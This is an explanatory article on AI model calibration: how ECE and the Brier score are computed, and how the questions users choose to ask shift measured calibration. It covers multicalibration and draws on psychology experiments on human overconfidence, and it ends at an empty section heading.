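# Calibration when users choose which questions get asked

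## What calibration is, and why it belongs to a set of questions

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. If a weather service is calibrated, it rains on about 60% of the days when the service gives a 60% chance of rain. Similarly, an AI model that answers questions is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Someone who cannot check an answer could then read the model's confidence as the chance that the answer is true.

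A single answer is either right or wrong, so calibration can only be measured over a set of questions. Researchers choose the questions in a test, but after a model's release its users choose them, and they ask about what they doubt, what is spreading online or what they hope to hear confirmed. The same model can be well calibrated on the researchers' questions and badly calibrated on the users' questions.

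Confidence is the probability that a model or person assigns to an answer being right, and accuracy is the share of answers that are right. A question pool is the set or distribution of questions used for a measurement. Curated test sets are pools that researchers assemble, with known answers. Live traffic is the queries that users send to a deployed system.

### Measuring calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level c, the answers it gives with confidence c are right with probability c. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, include the distribution of cases in this definition, so a predictor is calibrated only with respect to a particular distribution. Real models are not perfectly calibrated, so researchers need measures of how far off they are. In a toy example from Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*,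 a model names the animal in each of nine pictures.

| Model's answer | Confidence | True animal | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.51 | cat | no |
| cat | 0.58 | cat | yes |
| cat | 0.63 | toad | no |
| dog | 0.64 | dog | yes |
| dog | 0.70 | dog | yes |
| cat | 0.78 | cat | yes |
| toad | 0.83 | toad | yes |
| cat | 0.85 | cat | yes |
| toad | 0.92 | dog | no |

Six of the nine answers are right, an accuracy of 66.7%, and the model's mean confidence is 71.6%. Mean confidence minus accuracy is 4.9 percentage points, which is the model's overconfidence. A negative difference would mean the model was underconfident.

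That average lets errors in opposite directions cancel. The expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence, taking the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps with weights for the number of answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

With bins 0.2 wide, the two answers between 0.4 and 0.6 have a gap of 0.045, the four between 0.6 and 0.8 a gap of 0.0625, and the three above 0.8 a gap of 0.2. The ECE is (2 × 0.045 + 4 × 0.0625 + 3 × 0.2) ÷ 9, or 0.104. The choice of bins matters a good deal with so few answers, and halving the bin width raises the ECE to 0.176.

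A calibration curve, or reliability diagram, plots each bin's confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration lies on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. According to *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), long flat stretches indicate that higher confidence does not go with higher accuracy in that range.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The nine answers have a Brier score of 0.222, and the dog identified as a toad with 0.92 confidence accounts for over two fifths of it.

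If the model had instead attached a confidence of two thirds to every picture, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score would still be 0.222. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) explains that the Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The varied confidences in the table gain about as much through discrimination as they lose through miscalibration. A common measure of discrimination alone is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. It is 0.61 for the table and 0.5, the same as chance, for the constant two thirds.

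Calibration is also separate from accuracy. Pavlovic imagines ten pictures, seven of them cats, and a model that always answers "cat" with 70% confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the cats from the other three. Real systems with nearly the same accuracy can also differ widely in calibration. On the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, the second- and third-place models get 46.5% and 46.4% right, with calibration errors of 20 and 51 points respectively.

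### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for each possible next token. If the whole answer is one letter in a multiple-choice test, the probability of that letter can serve as the model's confidence. This doesn't work well for longer answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that the token probabilities are split among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Later training can also make token probabilities a worse measure of confidence. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that many models trained to follow instructions put nearly all the probability on one option, whatever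 the question.

The second method is to ask the model for a percentage. This works even when a company provides only the model's text, but the percentages are coarse. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé) reports only eight distinct values from Qwen3-32B on one test, with over half of the responses at exactly 95%. The percentages also depend on how the request is worded. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), rephrasing the confidence question while holding the answers fixed moved the stated confidence across an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of answers.

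A third way is to put the same question to the model several times and take the share of samples that agree. Results for this method conflict. Müller and colleagues compared four signals on 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions, and only agreement was well calibrated. The percentages stated by instruction-trained models were unrelated to accuracy. Meyer and colleagues found nearly the opposite on 99 trivia questions. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.96 for one model and 0.94 for the other, against 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement. For four of the first model's nine errors, three further samples all gave the same wrong answer, so those errors were systematic. This comparison is fragile because each model made only eight or nine errors. The two studies also tested different models, and Meyer's team drew three extra samples where Müller's drew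 ten. Probably no single signal is best for every model and every kind of question.

Agreement also measures something slightly different. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the chance that a particular answer is right from the chance that a newly sampled answer to the same question will be. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, its latest answer may still be correct.

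Each of these signals must be compared with a verdict on whether the answer is right, and some verdicts are wrong. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that automatic scoring had marked wrong, and found right answers among them that had looked like overconfident mistakes. Their corrections, which included dropping one disputed question, raised accuracy from 86% to 91% for one model and from 88% to 92% for the other.

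### ConfidenceBench

A recent test shows how these pieces fit together. For ConfidenceBench, published in July 2026, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, three times each. The first author wrote all the questions by hand, without help from a language model, and the team keeps them private so that they do not end up in training data. There are 50 in each of four categories:

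- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in the bottom
- arithmetic in which one rounding slip gives a plausible wrong answer
- recall of a specific word from a well-known book
- "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day

Each prompt asked for an answer from A to D and a whole number from 0 to 100, with the explanation that 25 means a random guess. One volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question.

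| Respondent | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank by Brier score and so call Claude Opus 4.6 the best calibrated. But the Brier score also rewards discrimination, so ECE is a better measure of calibration itself. The volunteer ranks first on ECE, with GPT-5 Standard and Claude Opus 4.6 too close to separate. Models have improved quickly on this kind of test. The web page for an earlier version, also titled *Confidence Bench* but with 100 questions and a different scoring scheme, lists a human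 tester at 397 points and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at −574.

The results by category matter more here than the ranking, because each model's overall figure depends on the mix of questions. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on the arithmetic. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models were underconfident. They stated 25% confidence but were right far more often, which suggests that something in the wording or the options gave answers away. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial and word-recall questions and slightly underconfident on the unknowable ones. The test's designers chose an equal split of 50 questions per category, and a test with 150 arithmetic questions would have produced different overall figures for the same models.

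ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that their 200 English questions may not represent other subjects, languages, long answers or extended conversations. They add that a stated percentage may partly reflect obedience to the prompt, and that outsiders cannot audit private questions.

### The same model on another pool

A model's calibration can change considerably with the pool of questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 11 models on six question sets. Overall, the models were 88% confident and 79% right. They were overconfident on logic problems from the American law-school entrance test, but all except the smallest were underconfident on school-level science questions.

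Those sets differ in more than difficulty, so the team built one in which only difficulty varies. Given a person's sex and current age, the model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from official life tables. The models' average confidence was 34.2% at 1 year, when the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% at 20 years, when the true probability was 92.0%. The same models were very overconfident at 1 year and clearly underconfident at 20 because their confidence changed less than their chance of being right. The effect was much weaker in models that reason step by step before answering than in ordinary chat models, but it did not disappear.

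Some question sets are deliberately built from questions that models get wrong. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how they built Humanity's Last Exam in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. A question went to human reviewers only if several leading models could not answer it. GPT-5, which was released later, got 25.3% right with a calibration error of 50 points. On ConfidenceBench, its ECE was about 7 points. The ratio between the two errors means little, because the first is calculated by squaring the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, which makes it at least as large as an ECE over the same bins. Still, nobody could predict either error from the other.

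A correction for miscalibration also depends on the set of questions it was learned from. A developer can use one test set to learn how far to lower a model's confidence, but *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports that a correction learned on a harder set of arithmetic problems generally made calibration worse on an easier set.

Nakkiran and colleagues note that their own definition "depends crucially on the distribution". A calibration figure thus describes a model on a particular pool of questions, and users replace that pool with their own questions. In the example of the nine pictures, suppose users never send in the three animals they recognise at once, and the model happens to be right about all three, with confidences of 0.70, 0.78 and 0.85. The model gets half of the remaining six right, at a mean confidence of 68.5%. Its overconfidence rises from 4.9 to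 18.5 percentage points, even though none of its answers has changed. The size of such a shift depends on how much more likely users are to ask the questions the model gets wrong than the ones it gets right.

This calculation is rarely possible for live traffic, which has no answer key and usually no recorded confidence. Most published studies of live traffic count errors instead. A model with 70% accuracy could be perfectly calibrated, if it was 70% confident in every answer, or heavily overconfident, if it was 95% confident.

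Three motives for asking matter most. Some people ask because they are in doubt. *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (ASL19, 2026) reports that as uncertainty grew during the 2026 Middle East conflict, users of the social network X asked its chatbot Grok whether circulating material was genuine. Others ask because they see a claim going viral. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted 1,671,841 English-language requests to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity to check posts on X between February and September 2025. Still others want confirmation of a view they already hold, and their wording may reveal the answer they hope for.

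## How the choice of questions changes measured calibration

Users' questions can differ from those in a test set in several ways, and each affects measured calibration differently. They may include more questions that the model answers with low confidence, more on a difficult topic, more that the model happens to get wrong, or more false claims to check.

### Selection on confidence

Suppose a model's answers are either confident or unsure. On a test set, its confidence is 2 percentage points away from its accuracy for the confident answers and 15 points away for the unsure ones. If 80% of the test answers are confident, the ECE is

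0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.046

People have less reason to ask about easy things, so perhaps only 30% of the answers in live traffic are confident. The ECE is then

0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.111

The ECE has more than doubled, but the model is as reliable at each confidence level as before. Users in this example choose questions based only on the model's confidence. They ask a random sample of the questions that the model would answer with 60% confidence, for instance, so the share of right answers at 60% stays the same. The calibration curve does not change, and the ECE rises only because the number of answers at each confidence level changes.

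Overconfidence changes with the mix of questions in the same way. If the confident answers are 2 points underconfident and the unsure ones 15 points overconfident, the model is 1.4 points overconfident on the test set and 9.9 points overconfident in live traffic. A developer can predict these live figures from the test-set curve and a log of the model's confidence in its live answers, without checking whether any live answer is right. A perfectly calibrated model has no gap at any confidence level, so its ECE stays at zero when the mix changes.

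### Selection by topic

Real users have topics in mind, and a model can be more reliable on one topic than on another at the same level of confidence. Suppose a model answers every question with 80% confidence and is right 90% of the time on settled facts and 70% of the time on breaking news. On a test set with equal numbers of both, it is right 80% of the time and therefore perfectly calibrated. If four fifths of users' questions are about breaking news, its accuracy is

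0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 70% = 74%

and it is 6 points overconfident. With the opposite mix it would be right 86% of the time and underconfident. Here the calibration curve itself has moved.

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found a hidden difference of this sort in a real model. They asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and used the consistency of its repeated answers as its confidence. The overall calibration curve ran close to the diagonal, but when they split the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. It was also worse for obscure people than for famous ones. The overall curve would therefore have misled anyone who planned to use the model mainly for questions about Indian history.

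The paper's title refers to grouping loss, which is the part of the Brier score that arises because answers with the same confidence have different chances of being right. The full score is the sum of three parts. Calibration loss comes from the difference between confidence and average accuracy at that confidence, and irreducible loss comes from outcomes that remain uncertain even when the true chance is known. For the model that always gives 80%, the parts are:

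| | Half breaking news | 80% breaking news | All breaking news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration loss | 0 | 0.0036 | 0.01 |
| Grouping loss | 0.01 | 0.0064 | 0 |
| Irreducible loss | 0.15 | 0.186 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.196 | 0.22 |

The model's confidence is always 10 percentage points away from the true chance, so calibration loss and grouping loss always add up to 0.01 (the square of 0.1). On the balanced test set, all of this error is grouping loss, which a calibration curve does not show. As users ask more about the news, more of the error becomes calibration loss, which the curve does show.

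Other visible features can have the same effect as topic. According to *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), models trained mainly for English, such as LLaMA3, are calibrated only in English, so an English test set is a poor guide to their reliability for users who write in Hindi. Difficulty matters too. In the age-at-death test by Michael and colleagues, the models were 24.6 points overconfident on the one-year questions and 11.5 points underconfident on the twenty-year questions. On a mix of 32% one-year and 68% twenty-year questions, these errors would cancel out on average. With 60% one-year questions, the models would be about 10 points overconfident, and with 10% they would be about 8 points underconfident.

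Harder questions raise overconfidence much more in some models than in others. Michael and colleagues measured how fast each model's overconfidence rose as the best achievable chance of a right guess fell. For Claude Haiku 3, a 10-point fall in that chance went with a rise of almost exactly 10 points in overconfidence, so the model's confidence hardly responded to difficulty. For DeepSeek-R1, the same fall went with a rise of only about half a point. If users ask harder questions than the test set contains, overconfidence will therefore rise much more in a model like Claude Haiku 3 than in one like DeepSeek-R1.

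Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of inputs changes but the chance of a right answer to each input stays the same. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026), a textbook on prediction with statistical guarantees, gives the example of a population in which some demographic groups become more common while the relation between a person's features and the outcome stays fixed. The breaking news example is a covariate shift if the model still gets 70% of the users' news questions right. If those questions are harder than the news questions in the test set, the change can't be described by topic alone.

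### Selection linked to errors

Users sometimes have information that a model lacks. Suppose people ask a model whether the harbour bridge is open today. The model's only information is that the bridge is open on 90% of days, so it always answers yes with 90% confidence. Over 100 days, this answer is right on 90 and wrong on 10. People are more likely to ask when they have seen a barrier or an unusual queue, so the model gets 20 queries on each open day and 60 on each closed day. It gives 1,800 right answers and 600 wrong ones, an accuracy of 75%.

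The ask ratio, r, measures this kind of selection. At a given confidence, it is how many times likelier users are to ask a question if the model's answer would be wrong than if it would be right. In the bridge example r is 3. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect is known, turns the ask ratio into an accuracy. Let c be the share of right answers at some confidence level in the original question pool; for a calibrated model, c is equal to the confidence. Let a be the chance that users ask a question that the model would get right, so that r × a is the chance that they ask one it would get wrong. Then

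P(right, given asked) = a × c ÷ (a × c + r × a × (1 − c)) = c ÷ (c + r(1 − c))

The unknown a cancels, so it does not matter whether users ask one in ten of the possible questions or one in a million. Only the ratio counts. For a calibrated model, the formula gives these accuracies among the questions that users ask:

| Confidence | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 60% | 43% | 33% |
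| 80% | 89% | 80% | 67% | 57% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 75% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 97% |

The selection divides the odds of a right answer by r. When r is 3, a confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. A confidence of 60% means odds of 3 to 2, which become 1 to 2, or 33%.

With an ask ratio of 3, the model is 15 points overconfident at 90% confidence and 27 points overconfident at 60%. The gap is widest at about 63% confidence and is zero at 0% and 100%. At 99% confidence, accuracy falls by only 2 points, but the share of wrong answers nearly triples, from 1% to 2.9%. That increase could matter a lot to someone who treats such answers as certain.

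Selection can also make a model underconfident. If the city announces bridge closures on the radio, people have less reason to ask on closed days, and the ask ratio r may fall below 1. With r = 0.5, a model that is 80% confident is right 89% of the time. Selection can also hide miscalibration. A model that is right 90% of the time on the test set when it is 75% confident is underconfident, but with r = 3 it would be right 75% of the time in live use and look calibrated.

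These changes are hard to detect from the model's average confidence. Suppose half of the test answers have 90% confidence and half have 60%, and the model is calibrated at both levels. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%. Now suppose users are three times as likely to ask each question the model gets wrong as each one it gets right. Accuracy falls to 50%. Wrong answers are more common at 60% confidence, so the share of answers at that level rises from half to three fifths, but this lowers mean confidence only slightly, to 72%.

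The calibration curve stays the same if the ask ratio is 1 at every confidence level, as it is when users select on confidence alone. When selection by topic raises the share of breaking news from half to four fifths, the ask ratio is about 1.4. Users become that much likelier to ask the questions the model gets wrong, because more of the wrong answers are about the news. An evaluator can calculate this ratio from the topics and the test results, but can't do the same in the bridge example, because the question is worded the same on open and closed days.

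### A changed base rate of true claims

When people ask a model to check claims, the proportion of claims that are true also affects measured calibration. Suppose a test set has 500 true and 500 false claims, and the model rates 100 of them "70% likely true". If the model is calibrated, 70 of those claims are true and 30 are false, so it gave this rating to 14% of the true claims and 6% of the false ones.

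Suppose next that users send in 1,000 claims and only 200 are true. At the same rates, 28 true claims (14% of 200) and 48 false ones (6% of 800) get the verdict "70% likely true", so only about 37% of the claims with that verdict are true. The odds that a claim with that verdict is true fall by a factor of 4, from 7:3 to 7:12, because the odds that any submitted claim is true have fallen from 1:1 to 1:4.

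The effect on negative verdicts is the opposite. In the new pool, only about 6% of the claims that the model rates "20% likely true" are true. The model is 80% confident that these claims are false, but it is right about 94% of the time. It is now overconfident when it calls a claim true and underconfident when it calls one false, and averaging over both kinds of verdict could hide these errors.

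The calculation assumes that true and false claims each receive every verdict at the same rate as in the test set. In other words, it assumes a base-rate shift, also called a label shift, in which the proportions of true and false claims change but each kind looks the same as before. The assumption fails if users mostly send in false claims that sound plausible. For example, if the model gives the verdict "70% likely true" to 12% of the users' false claims instead of 6%, only about 23% of the claims with that verdict are true.

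Changes in base rates have long been a problem for classifiers. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker explain that training data, such as data from medical case-control studies, may not reflect how common each class really is. When it doesn't, the probabilities a classifier learns are not valid for the real population. The paper gives a simple procedure for adjusting them.

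### What evaluators can repair

An evaluator who wants to predict live calibration from a test set needs different information for each kind of selection.

| What selection depends on | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence | The model's confidence in its live answers |
| Visible features, such as topic or language | Test results for each kind of question, and the live mix |
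| Only whether a claim is true | The share of true claims in live traffic |
| Something that only the user knows | A record of what the user knew, or checked live answers |

Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, draws similar distinctions for the reverse problem, in which researchers have a selected sample and want to know about the whole population. If selection depends only on recorded features, or only on the outcome, they can correct for it. If it depends on both, they can correct for it only if they also recorded whatever drove the selection. Her example is a study of a drug's side effects in which doctors decided who got the drug. The researchers should record everything the doctors used to decide, even factors that don't directly influence side effects.

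In live traffic, the equivalent would be to record why each person asked. Chatbots rarely have that information, so evaluators face unobserved selection, which the table describes as something only the user knows. They cannot measure its size from test data. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the test questions it answers with 80% confidence, and it gives 1,000 live answers with the same confidence. If the ask ratio r is 1, 800 of those answers are right, but if r is 3, only 571 are. The test results, the users' words and the model's confidences could be identical in both cases, so evaluators cannot use them to tell which case they are in. At best, they can assume a limit on r and calculate a range of possible accuracies.

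Evaluators have rarely tested the exact question that a user asks, so they have to estimate a model's reliability from questions with the same topic, language or apparent difficulty. Within each such group, users may still choose the questions that the model gets wrong, so the estimate depends on which features of the questions evaluators record as well as which features the questions have. This problem applies even to factual questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?", which has the same answer for everyone and where anyone could in principle check the model's answer if that answer is fixed.

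When test questions and live traffic differ in visible features, evaluators can correct for this covariate shift by reweighting the test questions to match the traffic. But every kind of question that users ask must have a chance of appearing in the test set, as the theorem in Angelopoulos and colleagues requires. If the test set has no questions about breaking news, evaluators can't use reweighting to measure calibration on breaking news.

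Adjusting for confidence alone may not be enough either, because the calibration curve can differ between question sets. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), one correction based on token probabilities did worse than the uncorrected probabilities on a different set of mathematics questions, apparently because the relationship between token probability and agreement among answers had changed.

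### Multicalibration

Calibrating a model separately for many kinds of question can help prepare it for a change in the mix of questions. Multicalibration is calibration within each of many groups of cases, which may overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a standard of fairness for predictions about people. A lender's model can be calibrated for a poor district by giving everyone there the district's average chance of repaying a loan, but this harms the residents who are very likely to repay. Multicalibration rules this out if a simple computation on the lender's data can identify those residents as a group.

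In mathematical terms, let X be a question with everything visible about it, f(X) the model's confidence, and Y a number that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Calibration requires that, at every confidence level, the average of Y − f(X) is zero. Multicalibration requires that

E[(Y − f(X)) × h(X) | f(X)] = 0

for every group in a chosen collection, where E stands for the average, the bar means "at each level of", and h(X) is 1 for questions in the group and 0 for all others. The function h can also take other values and act as a weight. If h(X) is the number of times more common a question is in live traffic than in the test set, the equation states exactly that the model is calibrated on live traffic. A model that satisfies it for many such weights stays calibrated under all the corresponding covariate shifts, and its developer does not have to know in advance which shift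 will happen.

A developer can multicalibrate a model's confidence after training without changing its answers. An algorithm finds the group and confidence level where the gap between confidence and accuracy matters most, based on the size of the gap and the number of cases. It replaces the confidence there with the observed accuracy and repeats until the remaining gaps are small. The model that answers everything with 80% confidence needs only two corrections, to 90% for settled facts and 70% for breaking news. It is then calibrated for any mix of the two topics, and its Brier score on the balanced test set improves from 0.16 to 0.15.

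Multicalibration thus protects against selection when users choose questions by the model's confidence, or by visible features if the collection of groups includes the right ones. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) cites earlier work in which multicalibrated predictors roughly matched, and often beat, standard reweighting methods under covariate shift, both overall and within subgroups. Multicalibration by visible features does not generally protect against a change in the base rate, because the truth of a claim is not one of those features.

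The choice of groups is difficult in practice. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that calibration for every conceivable group would require essentially perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a small sample. But a shorter list of groups can leave large errors in place. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, studied a predictor that estimates the chance that a language model's answer is right. They had already multicalibrated it by topic. For computer-security answers with 70–80% confidence, it still looked well calibrated, with a mean confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. They then separated the answers according to the model's written reasoning:

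| Computer-security answers with 70–80% confidence | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning considers several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| All other answers | 76.4% | 90.6% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the answers came from reasoning that considered several possibilities. If users asked more ambiguous questions and that share rose to 80%, accuracy would fall to about 58% while confidence stayed near 76%, assuming accuracy within each group did not change. Every question would still be about computer security, so correcting for topic would not help.

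When Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on features of the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim, the Brier score on new questions fell by between 4.5% and 15.0% on four question sets. Groups based on reasoning alone also improved calibration across topics, without using the topic itself. Part of the difference between topics apparently came from how the model they studied, Qwen3-8B, reasoned about them. But such groups only help against selection that shows up in the prompt or the reasoning.

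### Perfect calibration and selection by users

Whether a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated whatever users ask depends on what "perfectly calibrated" means. A model that is calibrated only on average over a test set may not, as the example with breaking news shows. A stronger definition requires the model's confidence in every answer to equal the true chance that the answer is right, given all the information available to the model. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that such a model is multicalibrated for every collection of groups, so users cannot make it miscalibrated by selecting questions based on that information.

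An experiment by Zadrozny illustrates why it helps to estimate the chance for each input, though it measured error rates rather than calibration. She trained several methods on biased samples in which people under 30 were nine times as likely to appear as older people, then tested them on the unbiased population. Logistic regression estimates the chance of each outcome directly from a person's features, and its disadvantage from the biased data shrank as the samples grew. Naive Bayes, which assumes that features are independent within each class, made more errors as the biased samples grew.

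The model in the bridge example gives the true chance based on what it knows. The bridge is open on 90% of days and the model can't tell the days apart, yet only 75% of the answers that users receive are right. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend forecasters in a similar position. In their example, a forecaster predicts an 80% chance of rain for each of ten days in one city, where it rains on eight of them, and a 20% chance in another, where it rains on two. The mayor of the rainier city complains that its sunny days got much worse forecasts than the other city's sunny days. The complaint is unreasonable, because nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny. The forecaster has made no mistake, but people who only look at the forecast there on days that turn out to be sunny would see an 80% chance of rain every time, and it would never rain.

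Full protection would require a model that is never uncertain. This follows from the formula for the ask ratio, because the accuracy c ÷ (c + r(1 − c)) equals c for every value of r only if c is 0 or 1. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, reach the same conclusion from multicalibration. Their groups can depend on the outcome as well as on visible features. If one group contains all the cases with a particular outcome, a multicalibrated model has to predict every outcome exactly, which is impossible if the outcomes are partly random. However, they also prove that a model can stay calibrated under a particular set of expected shifts, including some that change the chance of an outcome given the visible features, if a single model can satisfy the conditions for all of them.

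A defender of the objection could reply that the model should be calibrated on live traffic. Being asked is evidence that the bridge may be closed, and a model that took this into account would answer with 75% confidence and be right 75% of the time. This works, but the developer has to check enough live answers to learn the new figure, and that figure stays accurate only while users keep asking for the same reasons. If the city starts announcing closures on the radio and the ask ratio falls to 0.5, the answer will be right 95% of the time, and the model will be 20 points underconfident. The 75% is also an average over people who have seen the barrier and people who haven't. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) shows that confidence that is calibrated on average may not be calibrated among people with a particular level of confidence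 of their own.

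## What studies of human confidence found about chosen questions

Psychologists studied how the choice of questions affects people's calibration long before anyone measured it in language models. Since the 1970s they have asked volunteers questions with two possible answers, such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants. The volunteers pick an answer and state their confidence in it, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. They are usually overconfident. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, report the classic finding that people are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 100% sure, and about 75% when they say 90%. Many psychologists concluded that human reasoning is biased, but a few suspected that the overconfidence came from how the questions were chosen.

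### Cues that work and questions where they fail

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that people's confidence fits the environment they know. In their theory, someone who doesn't remember the populations of two German cities looks for a cue, a fact that tends to go with size, such as whether a city has a football team in the Bundesliga, Germany's top division. In the late 1980s, if only one of two large West German cities had a team, that city was the bigger one in 91% of cases. People who have picked up this pattern from experience choose the city with the team and are about 91% confident. If that cue doesn't distinguish the cities, they try another, such as whether one is a state capital. If no cue works, they guess and report 50% confidence.

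This kind of confidence is right on average for pairs of cities picked at random, but quiz writers prefer hard questions or ones with surprising answers. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of whether New York or Rome is farther north. The answer is Rome, and almost everyone gets it wrong. A quiz is much less likely to ask the same question about Berlin and Rome.

Suppose there are 100 pairs of cities in which only one city has a Bundesliga team, and the city with the team is bigger in 91 of them. Someone who uses this cue to guess which city is bigger is 91% confident and, on a random sample of the pairs, right about 91% of the time. If a quiz writer keeps all nine pairs where the cue fails and only 21 of the others, the same person is still 91% confident but gets 21 out of 30 right, or 70%. If the quiz writer leaves out those nine pairs instead, the person will be underconfident.

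To avoid this, researchers can ask about items drawn at random from a natural set, such as all cities above a certain size. This method is called representative sampling, and the idea comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. As Dhami and colleagues explain, he accused his field of a double standard because researchers took care in choosing which people to test but very little in choosing which situations to test them in.

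### The experiments with German cities

Gigerenzer and colleagues randomly chose 25 of the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and made a question from each of the 300 possible pairs. They asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz these questions, along with 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether the zip was invented before or after 1920. A second experiment used 97 new students and 210 pairs from a new random sample of cities.

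| Questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, random city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 |
| First experiment, general knowledge | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 |
| Second experiment, random city pairs | 78.1% | 75.3% | 2.8 |
| Second experiment, general knowledge | 71.6% | 56.2% | 15.4 |

In the first experiment, students who said they were certain were right 90.8% of the time about the cities but only 72.4% of the time on general knowledge. On the cities, students were still underconfident when they gave low figures and overconfident when they gave high ones, but these errors cancelled out in the average. The researchers had warned half of the students that people tend to overestimate their knowledge, but the warning had no measurable effect on their confidence.

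After every 50 questions, the students also guessed how many they had got right. On general knowledge, these guesses were only about one too low on average, although the students' confidence in the individual answers implied about seven more right answers than they had. On the cities, the guesses were about nine too low. Gigerenzer and colleagues explain this by comparing the students to a wine taster whose friend sometimes tests him with an untypical bottle. The taster has good reason to be confident about each wine, but he expects to do worse over many tastings because he knows his friend's habits. Similarly, the students seem to have based their guesses on earlier quizzes, which included trick questions. In interviews after the second experiment, most said they were certain of each answer they had marked 100%, but knew that some of those answers would turn out to be wrong.

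City questions and general-knowledge questions differ in subject as well as in how the researchers chose them. To check whether the subject mattered, Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 of the 300 city questions to match the general-knowledge questions in difficulty. The calibration curve for these 50 showed the same overconfidence as the curve for general knowledge. The students had already answered and stated their confidence, so the overconfidence came entirely from which questions the researchers kept. But the 50 questions were also harder than the rest, so the check could not show whether selection or difficulty was responsible.

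### The objection that random questions are easier

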